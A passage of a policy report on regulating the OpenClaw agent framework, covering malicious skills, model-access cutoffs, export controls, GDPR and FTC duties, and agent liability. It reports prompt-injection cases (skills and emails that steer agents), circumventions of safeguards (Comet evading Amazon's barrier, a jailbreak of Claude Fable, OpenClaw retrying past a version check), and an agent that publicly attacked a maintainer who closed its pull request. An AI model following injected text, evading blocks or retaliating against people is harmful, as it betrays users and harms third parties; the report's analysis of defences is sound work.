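Around the start of February 2026, the security company Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious, about one in eight. It traced 335 of these to a single campaign. Malicious skills were easy to publish because ClawHub accepted skills from anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old. The project first added a button for reporting suspicious skills and hid any skill that more than three people had reported.

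On 7 February Steinberger announced on OpenClaw's blog that the project had partnered with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, to check the skills. ClawHub packs each new skill into a single file, calculates a digital fingerprint and looks it up among the files VirusTotal already knows. If it finds no match, ClawHub sends VirusTotal the whole file, and a language model reads the code and instructions and describes what they do. ClawHub publishes skills that seem harmless, attaches a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of any judged malicious. It also rescans every skill daily, which helps when an author changes a skill after approval or researchers recognise a new kind of attack.

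OpenClaw warned at the time that the scans would not catch everything. A malicious skill may contain no harmful code, only ordinary sentences that persuade the agent to do something harmful. Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's scanners and found that all of them missed many doubtful skills. Still, scanning every upload makes an attack harder than it would be if one account could upload hundreds of skills unchecked.

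An authority could support this work with the DSA. ClawHub stores and publishes other people's files, so it appears to be a hosting service, and Article 16 would require it to deal with notices from Europeans. A national cybersecurity agency could send it lists of malicious skills. But the duty to give trusted flaggers priority does not apply to small businesses, and the foundation would probably count as one. The agency would then have to rely on the foundation's goodwill for a quick response, which has not been a problem so far.

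Deleting a skill from ClawHub does not remove copies that people have already installed. ClawHub could publish a list of withdrawn skills, and OpenClaw could check the list regularly and disable any listed skill it found on the user's machine. Some users would object to a remote off switch in software they run themselves, and a fork could leave it out.

### Websites that refuse agents

An agent that shops, books or pays has to use other companies' websites, and those companies can try to keep it out. This measure has an unusual advantage for a regulator because it works on the agent's actions, wherever the software came from. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, are in a dispute over how far the law supports such a refusal.

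Perplexity's web browser, Comet, contains an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon sued in a federal court in California on 4 November 2025. It alleged that the agent posed as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that when Amazon put up a technical barrier in August, within a day Perplexity released an update that got around it. Perplexity replied that customers may choose their own assistant and that Amazon wanted people to see its advertisements. Amazon has a commercial interest, since it offers its own shopping agents.

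On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site while the case continued. She found that Amazon would probably succeed under federal and Californian laws against unauthorised computer access. In her view, the agent needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. A federal appeals court suspended the order later that month while it considered Perplexity's appeal, so Comet could keep shopping on the site.

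Even a final victory for Amazon would be hard to apply to OpenClaw. A court can order Perplexity, as a company, to change its product. If 10,000 people run OpenClaw at home, Amazon would have to find and sue each of them, which no retailer wants to do to its customers. It could close their accounts or block the agents technically, as several American financial institutions did with a third-party agent in October. But an agent that operates the user's browser from the user's IP address looks much like the user, and stricter tests would also annoy people who are shopping for themselves, especially those who use screen readers or other aids.

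A legal right to refuse agents would also give large websites a good deal of power over which assistants people can use. Amazon could admit its own agent and refuse all others, however safe. A narrower rule might let a site refuse agents that are insecure or don't identify themselves, but not refuse an agent only because a competitor made it. Someone would then have to decide which agents are secure, and free software would need an organisation willing to pay for the assessment.

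### Speed against lawful use

Removal is one of the fastest measures available, while formal investigations take months or years. The DeepSeek app disappeared from the Italian app stores within two days of the Garante's first letter, and GitHub took less than a day to remove youtube-dl. Speed matters when a flaw lets strangers take over thousands of computers and each new installation exposes another.

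Removal mostly harms people who have done nothing wrong. Researchers lose the place where they report flaws, companies that build on the code lose their source of updates, and careful users face the same restrictions as careless ones. Attackers lose very little, because they know where to find copies. Removing all of OpenClaw from GitHub could therefore leave its users less safe, at least for the first few weeks.

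It also matters who decides on a removal. GitHub, Apple and Google each control the easiest route to a great deal of software, and a company that fears liability will tend to remove too much. GitHub did so with youtube-dl, and again in 2022 when it took down the code of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service, after the US government imposed sanctions on it. In the DeepSeek case, Apple and Google removed too little, if Kamp was right about the law. The DSA offers some protection, since a host must normally give an uploader reasons for a removal and larger platforms must hear complaints. A binding order that a court can review offers more. In the United States, such an order would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which can protect computer code as speech.

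South Korea's approach is probably the best model for agent frameworks. If researchers found a critical flaw in OpenClaw, an authority could ask the foundation, GitHub and npm to stop offering the affected version to new users until a fix was ready, while keeping the bug reports and the update channel open. The foundation would have good reason to agree, since it releases fixes quickly and does not want its users hacked. Nobody would be working on a fix for an abandoned fork, so the authority would have to decide whether to make the pause permanent.

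## Cutting off access to AI models, 2026

If GitHub removed OpenClaw, copies already installed would keep running. But most of them depend on a language model that runs on an outside provider's computers, and they can do very little without it. The provider can therefore stop an agent on a machine that no authority can reach, even if the owner installed the agent months ago and never updated it.

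A model provider can cut off an agent because the agent needs the provider's model at every step, and each request carries a credential tied to an account. The provider can set conditions for that account, limit its use, charge it more or suspend it. The provider also receives the text of the task so far, including any emails and web pages the agent has read, so it knows far more about what the agent is doing than an app store or a code host does.

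Two providers restricted OpenClaw in 2026 because it was expensive to serve. The US government separately forced one of them to withdraw two models because of what those models could do. Neither measure was meant to make OpenClaw safer, but both give a good idea of what an authority could achieve through a provider.

### Flat-rate subscriptions

People usually pay for a model in one of two ways. A subscription has a fixed monthly price and suits somebody who types questions or uses the provider's own apps. An API key is a password for programs, and the provider bills its owner by the token, a unit of text usually a bit shorter than a word. Many OpenClaw users preferred the fixed price of a subscription because an agent can work all night. According to VentureBeat (2026), some people who paid $20 to $200 a month for Claude, the model family of the American company Anthropic, used tokens worth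 hundreds or even thousands of dollars more than they paid.

Early in 2026 Anthropic began checking which program sent it requests, to try to keep out tools like OpenClaw, according to VentureBeat. In February Google restricted the accounts of people who had used OpenClaw through Antigravity, its coding tool. Varun Mohan, an engineer at Google DeepMind, blamed "malicious usage" for slowing the service down, but accepted that some of these users had not known they were breaking the terms. Several users said they had lost their entire Google accounts, while Google DeepMind told VentureBeat it had cut off only their access to Antigravity. Steinberger announced that OpenClaw would drop support for Google.

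On 27 February Google restored everyone's access, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), but kept the rule and added OpenClaw to it by name. Anyone who wanted to use such a tool with Google's models needed an API key. Google's *License, Terms of Service, and Privacy Notices* for Gemini CLI, a related tool, warns that users can lose their accounts for using its login with OpenClaw. In *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reported a new ban after Google had announced an automatic reinstatement.

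From 4 April, Anthropic's subscribers could still connect Claude to OpenClaw, but they had to pay for what they used. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, telling users, "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools." TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) quotes an email to customers that gave the same reason, an "outsized strain" on Anthropic's systems. Outside tools often used more computing power than Anthropic's own because they were worse at reusing text that the model had already processed.

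Some users faced bills 10 to 50 times as high, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). The same article estimates that one agent could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of tokens in a day. That must be an extreme case, since VentureBeat's figures for a whole month are lower. Anthropic offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription and discounts of up to 30%. Steinberger and the investor Dave Morin tried to negotiate but say they won only a week's delay. Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying popular features before locking out open source.

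Anthropic then changed its policy twice. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that in May Anthropic announced a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200 for outside agents, which many developers regarded as a cut, and that OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of its coding agent. Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June, the day the credits were due to start. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* confirms that outside apps still draw on the ordinary subscription limits.

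The current terms are hard to reconcile with that notice. Anthropic forbids outside developers from using subscribers' logins to send requests for them, and reserves the right to enforce this without warning, but it lets subscribers sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code. OpenClaw seems to rely on this distinction. According to its documentation page *Anthropic*, the framework starts the user's own copy of Claude Code and gives it the task without reading the login. By November 2026, users could apparently run OpenClaw on a Claude subscription again.

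These restrictions took effect within days and in every country at once, unlike any measure in the earlier cases. But they changed only the price of model access. OpenClaw had the same security flaws with an API key as with a subscription, and a provider has little commercial reason to turn away an insecure agent whose owner pays for every token.

### The order of 12 June

The US Commerce Department used the same point of control for a different purpose. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

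Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter gave no details of the national security concern, according to Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026).

The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and had the model find several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if it is correct, the order kept Fable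 from foreigners because of something they could also do with a Chinese model.

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. It had often sent such letters to makers of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment about sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds:

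- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security
- a rule on items that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The law firm doubts that either covers what the department did. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had treated the remote use of cloud software as not being an export. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access and would be unnecessary if it already had that power. And a rule about a few named countries is an odd basis for a worldwide licence requirement. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, but the government soon lifted it, which gave the courts less reason to settle the question.

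Commerce first eased the requirement for Mythos on 26 June, when it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees. In a 30 June letter quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026), it told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either Mythos or Fable. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported the decision that evening. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) confirmed that Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July.

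After the order, an OpenClaw user in Lisbon who had chosen Fable only had to change a setting, because Anthropic's older models kept working. A company that had built a service on Fable had a harder time, because it got no warning and no date for the model's return. Users abroad had no say, and the Portuguese government could not have restored access even if it had considered the model safe.

In response to the government's action, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic reports that it blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so Fable became less useful for defensive security work, as CyberScoop noted. In the same article, Christopher Padilla, a former head of export administration at Commerce, blamed the episode on "ad hoc, transactional policymaking."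 Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### What an authority could ask for instead

An authority worried about insecure agents could act without shutting down a model. The easiest step would be to ask the model's provider to email a warning to the owners of accounts that appear to use a dangerous version of OpenClaw. The OpenClaw foundation has no list of the people who run its software, but a provider has an email address for every account. The warning would reach people who never read the news or the project's website, and nobody would have to provide identity documents.

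Stricter customer identification would be of limited help. In January 2024 Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, but the rule was not final when the administration changed a year later, and it covered rented computing power rather than access to models. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. An identity check can help an authority find out who pays for an agent after a crime, but it doesn't make the agent safer, and a thief using somebody else's API key looks like the owner. The exposed OpenClaw control pages that O'Reilly found in early 2026 leaked credentials of this kind.

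Providers could also look for harmful agent traffic. When an agent uses a skill, it normally sends the skill's instructions to the model, so the same malicious text may arrive from thousands of accounts. A provider could compare incoming text with the instructions of known malicious skills and refuse to continue when it found a match. This would protect people who had installed a skill before ClawHub deleted it. But attackers would start to vary the wording, and the check would miss code that the skill runs without calling the model. Other cases are harder because the provider sees only text. If an agent asks to delete 2,000 emails, the provider may not be able to tell whether the owner wants them deleted.

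A provider could also check which version of OpenClaw is sending requests and refuse those from any release with a critical flaw until the owner updates it. This would deal with the forgotten installations, because an owner whose assistant stops answering will usually investigate.

Anthropic already does something similar. When OpenClaw uses one kind of subscription credential, it contacts Anthropic directly and sends a Claude Code version number, which Anthropic uses to decide whether to allow newer models. According to OpenClaw, if Anthropic rejects the number as too old, the software retries with the number given in the rejection. A fork could get around a safety rule in the same way, because the check depends on what the software reports about itself. Careless owners, who are the bigger group, would probably not bother. But the foundation would first have to make OpenClaw report its own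 version on every request, and providers would have to decide what to do with programs that report nothing, including thousands of harmless ones people wrote for themselves.

### The powers behind such requests

No authority appears to have demanded any of these steps for OpenClaw. The European Commission has the best legal basis for demanding them. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against attackers, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, which covers the leading models. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. If its evaluation of a model raises a serious and substantiated concern, it can use Article 93 to request measures that reduce the risk, and it can fine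 a provider that does not comply.

The difficulty is that a systemic risk must, by definition, come from the model's advanced capabilities and be able to do damage on a large scale. A bug that lets a stranger into OpenClaw's gateway does not come from those capabilities. The Commission would have a good argument if criminals hijacked thousands of agents and used a leading model to attack hospitals, but a weak one if the agents were only losing their owners' files.

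The duty to report incidents is similarly limited, because it covers only serious ones, such as a death, serious harm to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act sets a deadline of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. Most accidents with personal agents would fall below the threshold, and the provider might never hear of them, because the damage happens on the user's machine. An authority would learn more about OpenClaw from a regular count of hijacked agents, grouped by framework and version, than from a few reports of serious incidents, but the Act does not specifically require such a count.

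American authorities have less to work with. The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but this too concerns disasters. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks (ways of bypassing a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse. It also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would consider how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could find it. A similar scale for hijacked agents would help authorities reserve suspension for the worst cases. But Anthropic can withdraw its promise because it is voluntary, and companies that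 haven't made such a promise aren't bound by it.

### Moving to another model

A user who dislikes a provider's conditions can switch to another model. OpenClaw's documentation suggests subscriptions from OpenAI and three Chinese services as alternatives to Claude. A week before Anthropic's April cut-off, Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) showed users how to move their agents to open-weight models. Hugging Face was promoting its own paid service, but the move does take only a few commands.

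For everyday work, an open-weight model may already be good enough. Hugging Face recommends GLM-5, citing its excellent scores on Terminal Bench, a test of tasks on a computer's command line. The usual objection, that open-weight models trail the best closed ones, matters most for an order like the one on Fable, which can keep people away from a new ability only until a model they can download has it too.

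However, few people can run the best open-weight models at home. For a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, Hugging Face's guide recommends a much smaller model, which is less capable. Someone who wants the best open-weight model will normally rent access from a company that hosts it, and an authority can send that company the same requests it sends Anthropic. But the authority would have to deal with dozens of companies instead of three or four, and some would be in countries that would not cooperate.

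The gap hardly matters for the ordinary dangers of OpenClaw. An agent doesn't need the latest model to delete an inbox or send a password to a stranger. A weaker model may be more dangerous here, because it may be easier to trick, as DeepSeek's was in the US government's phishing tests. A rule that pushed people from a well-defended hosted model to an old one on a laptop would make them less safe, and nobody could then monitor their agents.

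It is unclear how many people switched in April. Axios reported that some were looking into local models, and several developers said online that they were leaving, though people who say this do not always leave. Anthropic's restriction was mild, since anyone willing to pay could stay. A provider that demanded identity documents or blocked agents by mistake would probably lose more users.

### Privacy and rival products

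The most effective measures require the provider to read a lot of user data. A personal agent may send it a family's medical letters, bank statements and private messages, which also contain information about people who never agreed to this. Anthropic already keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and admits that this hurts its relations with customers. If the law also required identity checks, the company would hold people's private correspondence together with proof of who they are. It would be much better for the provider to match requests automatically against a list of malicious skills and keep only the matches.

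Providers also compete with the agents they would be judging. Anthropic sells Claude Code, Google has Antigravity, and OpenAI employs Steinberger, who makes OpenClaw's technical decisions. VentureBeat pointed out that Google's crackdown came about a week after OpenAI announced it had hired him. Anthropic and Google's own explanation, a shortage of computing power, seems more convincing to me than a plot against a competitor, since both left the API open to OpenClaw's users.

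 Even so, Claude Code kept its flat rate while OpenClaw lost it, which is a considerable advantage for Anthropic's own product.

If the law required providers to refuse unsafe agents, they could use that duty as an excuse to turn away rivals. An authority could reduce that risk by deciding itself which versions are too dangerous to serve, publishing its reasons and applying the same test to the providers' own agents. Maintainers would need a quick way to appeal, since a wrong decision could disable most copies of their software in an afternoon. The authority would also need staff who can assess a new release of OpenClaw every few days, and few regulators have them.

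## Duties on businesses that run free software: Log4j, 2021–2022

The organisation that runs an agent can limit its access, watch what it does and switch it off, so an authority can make that organisation responsible for running the software safely even if the software has no vendor. American authorities took this approach in December 2021, after the disclosure of a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that records what other software is doing.

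Anyone who could get a specially written line of text into a program's log could use the flaw in Log4j to run their own code on the computer running that program. Few people install Log4j on purpose, but developers had built it into thousands of other programs, so security teams had to check hundreds of millions of devices for it. Volunteers maintain Log4j under the Apache Software Foundation, an American nonprofit that supports free software.

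The flaw came from a feature that an outside contributor had proposed in 2013. An expert review could have caught it at the time, but the volunteers had no resources for one, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The Board was a panel of American officials and industry experts who studied major incidents.

An engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw privately on 24 November 2021, and the maintainers released a fixed version on 10 December, the day after details began to circulate online. Within five days the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second. The maintainers had done most of what a regulator would ask of a manufacturer, but they could not install the fix on other people's computers and, like OpenClaw's foundation, had no list of their users.

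### Orders to agencies, warnings to companies

On 17 December the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued an emergency directive requiring civilian federal agencies to deal with the flaw. The Board says they had two weeks, while Brookings, an American think tank, gives the deadline as 23 December. CISA can give such orders to federal agencies but not to private companies, which mostly cooperate with it voluntarily.

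Other authorities did have power over companies. Insurance regulators in four states told the firms they supervise to deal with the flaw, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. On 4 January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, warned businesses in general. The FTC (2022) wrote that failing to find and patch copies of Log4j might break the law, and that it would use its "full legal authority" against companies that did not take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data.

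The warning cited the credit agency Equifax, which had agreed to pay $700 million after a known flaw exposed the data of 147 million people. That flaw was also in free software from the Apache Software Foundation, which paid none of the $700 million. Attackers got in about two months after a fix came out, because Equifax had not installed it.

The authorities did not order Log4j's maintainers to do anything. The FTC noted that volunteers often lack the staff and money to respond to incidents, and said it would consider this in its wider work. All these measures follow the principle that whoever runs the software must secure it, whether or not they paid for it.

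### How much the measures achieved

CISA told the Board that the FTC's warning had led many companies to act, but the Board called these reports anecdotal. The Board still recommended that other regulators copy the approach, with CISA supplying the technical advice and regulators using their legal powers to make companies follow it.

When the Board reported in July 2022, it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted. This is limited evidence of success, because many organisations did not collect information on such attacks and most reporting was voluntary. The Board also found that many organisations had still not fully patched their systems, and it expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer.

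One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from the Log4j flaw. The organisations that coped best already knew where they used Log4j, but many did not know. Lists of the components in each program should have helped, but none of the groups the Board interviewed about them reported using them to find vulnerable copies.

At least one federal server stayed unpatched despite the binding directive. In November 2022, CISA and the FBI disclosed that hackers working for the Iranian government had used it to break into a civilian federal agency (CISA 2022). The server ran VMware Horizon, a commercial product that contained Log4j. The hackers installed software to mine cryptocurrency and collect passwords. According to GovTech's *CISA ALERT*, they may have got in as early as February 2022, about two months after the directive.

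The FTC does not appear to have brought a public case over Log4j after the warning. *“Reasonable” Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases* (2024), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, examined cases that the FTC brought between 2002 and 2024 for unfair or deceptive security practices. In five complaints, the FTC criticised companies for patching too slowly, but all five concerned failures from before the Log4j flaw became public. The study leaves out cases under other laws, so there may have been a penalty under one of those.

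Authorities have punished companies over other unpatched flaws. New York's attorney general obtained $450,000 from US Radiology, whose firewall was too old to patch, according to The Record's *NY AG issues $450k penalty to US Radiology*. A ransomware attack had exposed information about nearly 200,000 of its patients. As in most such cases, the penalty came after the damage, because authorities seldom learn that a company is running unsafe software until somebody breaks in.

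### An agent in the customer inbox

European data protection law already contains the same principle. Suppose a travel agency with 12 employees connects OpenClaw to the inbox where customers send their bookings. The agency decides why and how to use the customers' data, so it is the controller under the GDPR, even though strangers wrote the software and somebody else runs the model. Four articles of the GDPR matter most.

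| GDPR | What the controller must do | What this could mean for the travel agency |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Use only the data it needs, keep them secure, and be able to show that it complies | Connect the bookings inbox and not the owner's whole account; regularly clear old customers from the agent's memory |
| Article 24 | Take suitable measures, keep them up to date, and be able to demonstrate them | Write down what the agent may do and which employee is in charge of it |
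| Article 32 | Provide security that suits the risk, considering current technology and cost, and test it regularly | Install updates, use a separate machine, and send the agent test emails that try to trick it |
| Article 35 | Assess the impact beforehand if a high risk is likely | Carry out the assessment before connecting the inbox |

Article 35 covers only some uses of an agent. Under European authorities' guidelines, an assessment is usually required when a use shows at least two of nine signs of high risk, which include new technology and sensitive data. A travel agency should probably do the assessment because it receives wheelchair requests and orders for kosher or diabetic meals, which can reveal a customer's health or religion. If the assessment shows a high risk that the agency cannot reduce, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts using the agent.

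The agency also needs a contract with the model provider, which receives the text of the emails and normally processes it on the agency's behalf. Business accounts usually include one. An owner who connects OpenClaw to a personal chatbot subscription to save money may not have one, and would then be breaking the GDPR even if no data leaked.

The agency also cannot ignore agents that its employees connect without asking, because Article 32 requires it to take steps so that people working under its authority handle personal data only on its instructions. It therefore has good reason to ask staff what they are running, since the Log4j response went worst where nobody knew what software was in use.

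The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, in a case about a break-in at Bulgaria's tax agency, that a data theft does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. But it also held that the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate, which would be difficult for a travel agency that kept no written records of them.

European authorities fine companies for weak security. In January 2026 the French authority fined a telecoms group €42 million after attackers accessed data tied to about 24 million subscriber contracts, according to Gibson Dunn's *Europe* (2026). The faults included poor checks on who was logging in. Nothing suggests that an AI agent was involved, but the same articles would apply if one had been.

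### Private users

Because of the GDPR's household exemption, someone whose agent only sorts the family's email has none of the duties in the table, even though the agent handles other people's data.

The Court of Justice reads this exemption narrowly. In 2003 it ruled that the exemption did not cover a Swedish woman who wrote about fellow parish volunteers on a website that anyone could read. In 2014 it refused the exemption to a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the public street. By the same reasoning, an agent's owner would probably lose the exemption if the agent published information about a neighbour online. A freelance translator who lets one agent handle both family and client email is a controller for the client email.

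The exemption covers the user, but the GDPR's recitals state that the regulation still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing. The model provider therefore remains responsible for how it handles the data it receives, but it cannot secure the user's laptop.

This leaves a gap, because a hobbyist's agent can be as insecure as a company's and may hold hundreds of messages from other people. Requiring every household to write an impact assessment would be hard to justify. Safer default settings in OpenClaw would help these users more, but only if the maintainers choose to provide them.

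### The American ban on unfair practices

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. The FTC relies mostly on a 1914 law that bans unfair and deceptive practices in commerce and so does not cover private use at home. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

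An American travel agency could easily fail this test. If its agent sent passport scans to a criminal, customers could suffer identity theft. They could not have avoided it, since most would not have known an agent was reading their messages. Faster replies would be a poor justification if a simple restriction would have prevented the leak. If the agency's website also promised "industry-standard" security, the FTC could call that deceptive.

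DFRLab found that the FTC often argues a company should have known of a danger because experts had warned about it or because similar attacks had been in the news. The FTC also points to cheap or free ways of preventing the harm. Both arguments would be easy to make about OpenClaw in late 2026. In eight of the complaints, the FTC criticised companies for giving people access to consumer data they did not need for their work, and it could make the same criticism of an agent with access to every folder.

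Financial institutions have a more specific duty under an FTC rule, which requires them to have procedures for assessing the security of applications that outsiders developed. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Patch Your Systems! Log4j Vulnerability Sparks a Warning From the FTC* (2022) says this presumably includes open-source software. A mortgage broker who installed OpenClaw without any checks could therefore break the rule even if nothing went wrong.

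The FTC has not said how it would apply any of this to agents. According to Forkast, the Congressional Research Service reported in July 2026 that no federal guidance specifically addressed agentic AI. A draft bill would make the FTC the main authority for consumer agents and create a register of them, but Congress has not passed it. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC's AI cases have mainly concerned what companies say about their products. But a case about an agent that leaked customers' data would not need a novel legal theory, and Mondaq notes that the agency remained active on data security in 2025 while moving away from such theories.

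### No penalty so far

As of early December 2026, no organisation is known to have been penalised or publicly investigated for running OpenClaw or another open-source agent insecurely. Two recent European cases are related but concern something else.

In September, Spain's data protection authority announced its first notification of a data breach carried out with an AI agent. *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attacker's agent logged in to an organisation's system, found a flaw by itself and was then able to change personal data and open invoices. The authority did not name the victim or the model and had not yet analysed the notification. It told organisations to cover AI attacks explicitly in their risk analyses and to check whether they could respond fast enough.

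The European Commission may also open investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic this month, over agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. These are large vendors with offices and lawyers, so regulators would learn little from these cases about a travel agency using free software.

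The absence of penalties does not show that organisations are running their agents safely. Investigations often take more than a year, and OpenClaw is only a year old. Companies may also report a leak without mentioning that an agent caused it. The GDPR already requires controllers to notify the authority of most breaches within 72 hours, so authorities could add a question to the form asking whether the organisation's own agent was involved and, if so, which framework and version it used. This would take little effort and give authorities their first reliable figures on breaches involving agents.

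### Updates are not enough

The comparison with Log4j works well for ordinary bugs. If a flaw in OpenClaw's gateway lets strangers in, the deployer should install the fix promptly, as companies had to do with Log4j. Even one component can need repeated patching. Log4j's maintainers released three more security updates before the end of December 2021 because researchers kept finding flaws. But once a company had installed the last of them, those particular attacks no longer worked on that copy.

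An agent can do harm without any such bug. A customer's email might contain an instruction to forward the last 20 bookings to another address. The model receives this in the same stream of text as its owner's instructions and may follow it, even if all the software is up to date. Developers can make such tricks less likely to succeed, but no update reliably stops all of them.

People also fall for tricks like this. In November 2026 Italy's authority fined the telecoms company Wind Tre €1.7 million over breaches that exposed 365,000 customers. The attackers had used fake technical-support calls and 2 million automated requests (Rijo, 2026, *Italy fines Wind Tre €1.7m over breaches that exposed 365,000 customers*). A company cannot make its staff impossible to fool, but it can limit how much data an attacker gets by fooling an employee or an agent.

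For an agent, then, reasonable security should mean limiting access as well as installing updates promptly. Simon Willison, a British programmer, coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out. The travel agency's agent has all three. The agency needs the emails from strangers, but it could let the agent write drafts and have an employee send them. It could also block the agent from opening web links, which can carry data out, and keep passport scans in a system the agent cannot reach.

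An agent limited to writing drafts saves less time, and an employee who has to approve 200 of them a day will soon stop reading them carefully. Approval works better if the agency requires it only for a few risky actions, such as sending an attachment or writing to a new address.

Authorities would also have to be specific about what they expect. In 2018 an American appeals court threw out an FTC order against the medical laboratory LabMD because the order required reasonable security in terms too vague to enforce. The FTC has written more detailed orders since then. An order about an agent could list the accounts it may open and the actions that need a person's approval, and those limits would still make sense after the next release of OpenClaw.

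### Can a small firm judge the risk?

A travel agency with 12 staff cannot be expected to audit an AI agent framework. Even organisations with large security departments struggled to find Log4j in their own systems. It may seem unfair to hold the agency responsible for weaknesses that OpenClaw's maintainers have not managed to remove.

Article 32 makes some allowance for this by taking account of cost and risk, so a small firm does not need a bank's security department. The agency can also reduce the danger without understanding the code, because deciding which inbox an agent may open is much easier than finding a flaw in its gateway. If that is too difficult, the agency can buy a product from a vendor that handles the security, or keep the agent disconnected from customer data. Its customers are even less able to judge the risk, and they did not choose to take it.

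However, thousands of small firms would have to do nearly the same assessment, and most would do it badly or not at all. Data protection authorities could do much of that work once, for all of them. Under Article 35 they must already publish lists of the kinds of processing that need an impact assessment, and they could add agents with access to customers' correspondence. They could publish a completed example with the list, including recommended settings for OpenClaw, so a travel agency would only have to adapt it. Someone would need to update the settings as the software changed, but the advice to keep passport scans away from the agent would last much longer.

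## Liability when an agent harms a stranger: the matplotlib incident, 2026

When a regulator fines a business for running an agent carelessly, the money goes to the state. Anyone the agent harmed usually has to bring a civil claim for compensation, which requires a defendant. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent publicly attacked a stranger, and at first nobody knew who was running the agent.

### A refused contribution

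Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. He had described a possible small speed improvement as a first task for beginners. Willison (2026) reported that a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted clearly AI-generated code for this task, and that Shambaugh closed the submission. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions because reviewing them takes volunteers' time. Shambaugh had also spent longer describing the task than doing it himself would have taken, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it.

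The agent, which went by the name MJ Rathbun, responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The post's URL includes the date 11 February. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that the agent had researched him and got some facts obviously wrong. A few days later, he noted that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen took the agent's side, mostly where people had read its post without his account. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with AI-invented quotations attributed to him, and withdrew the article.

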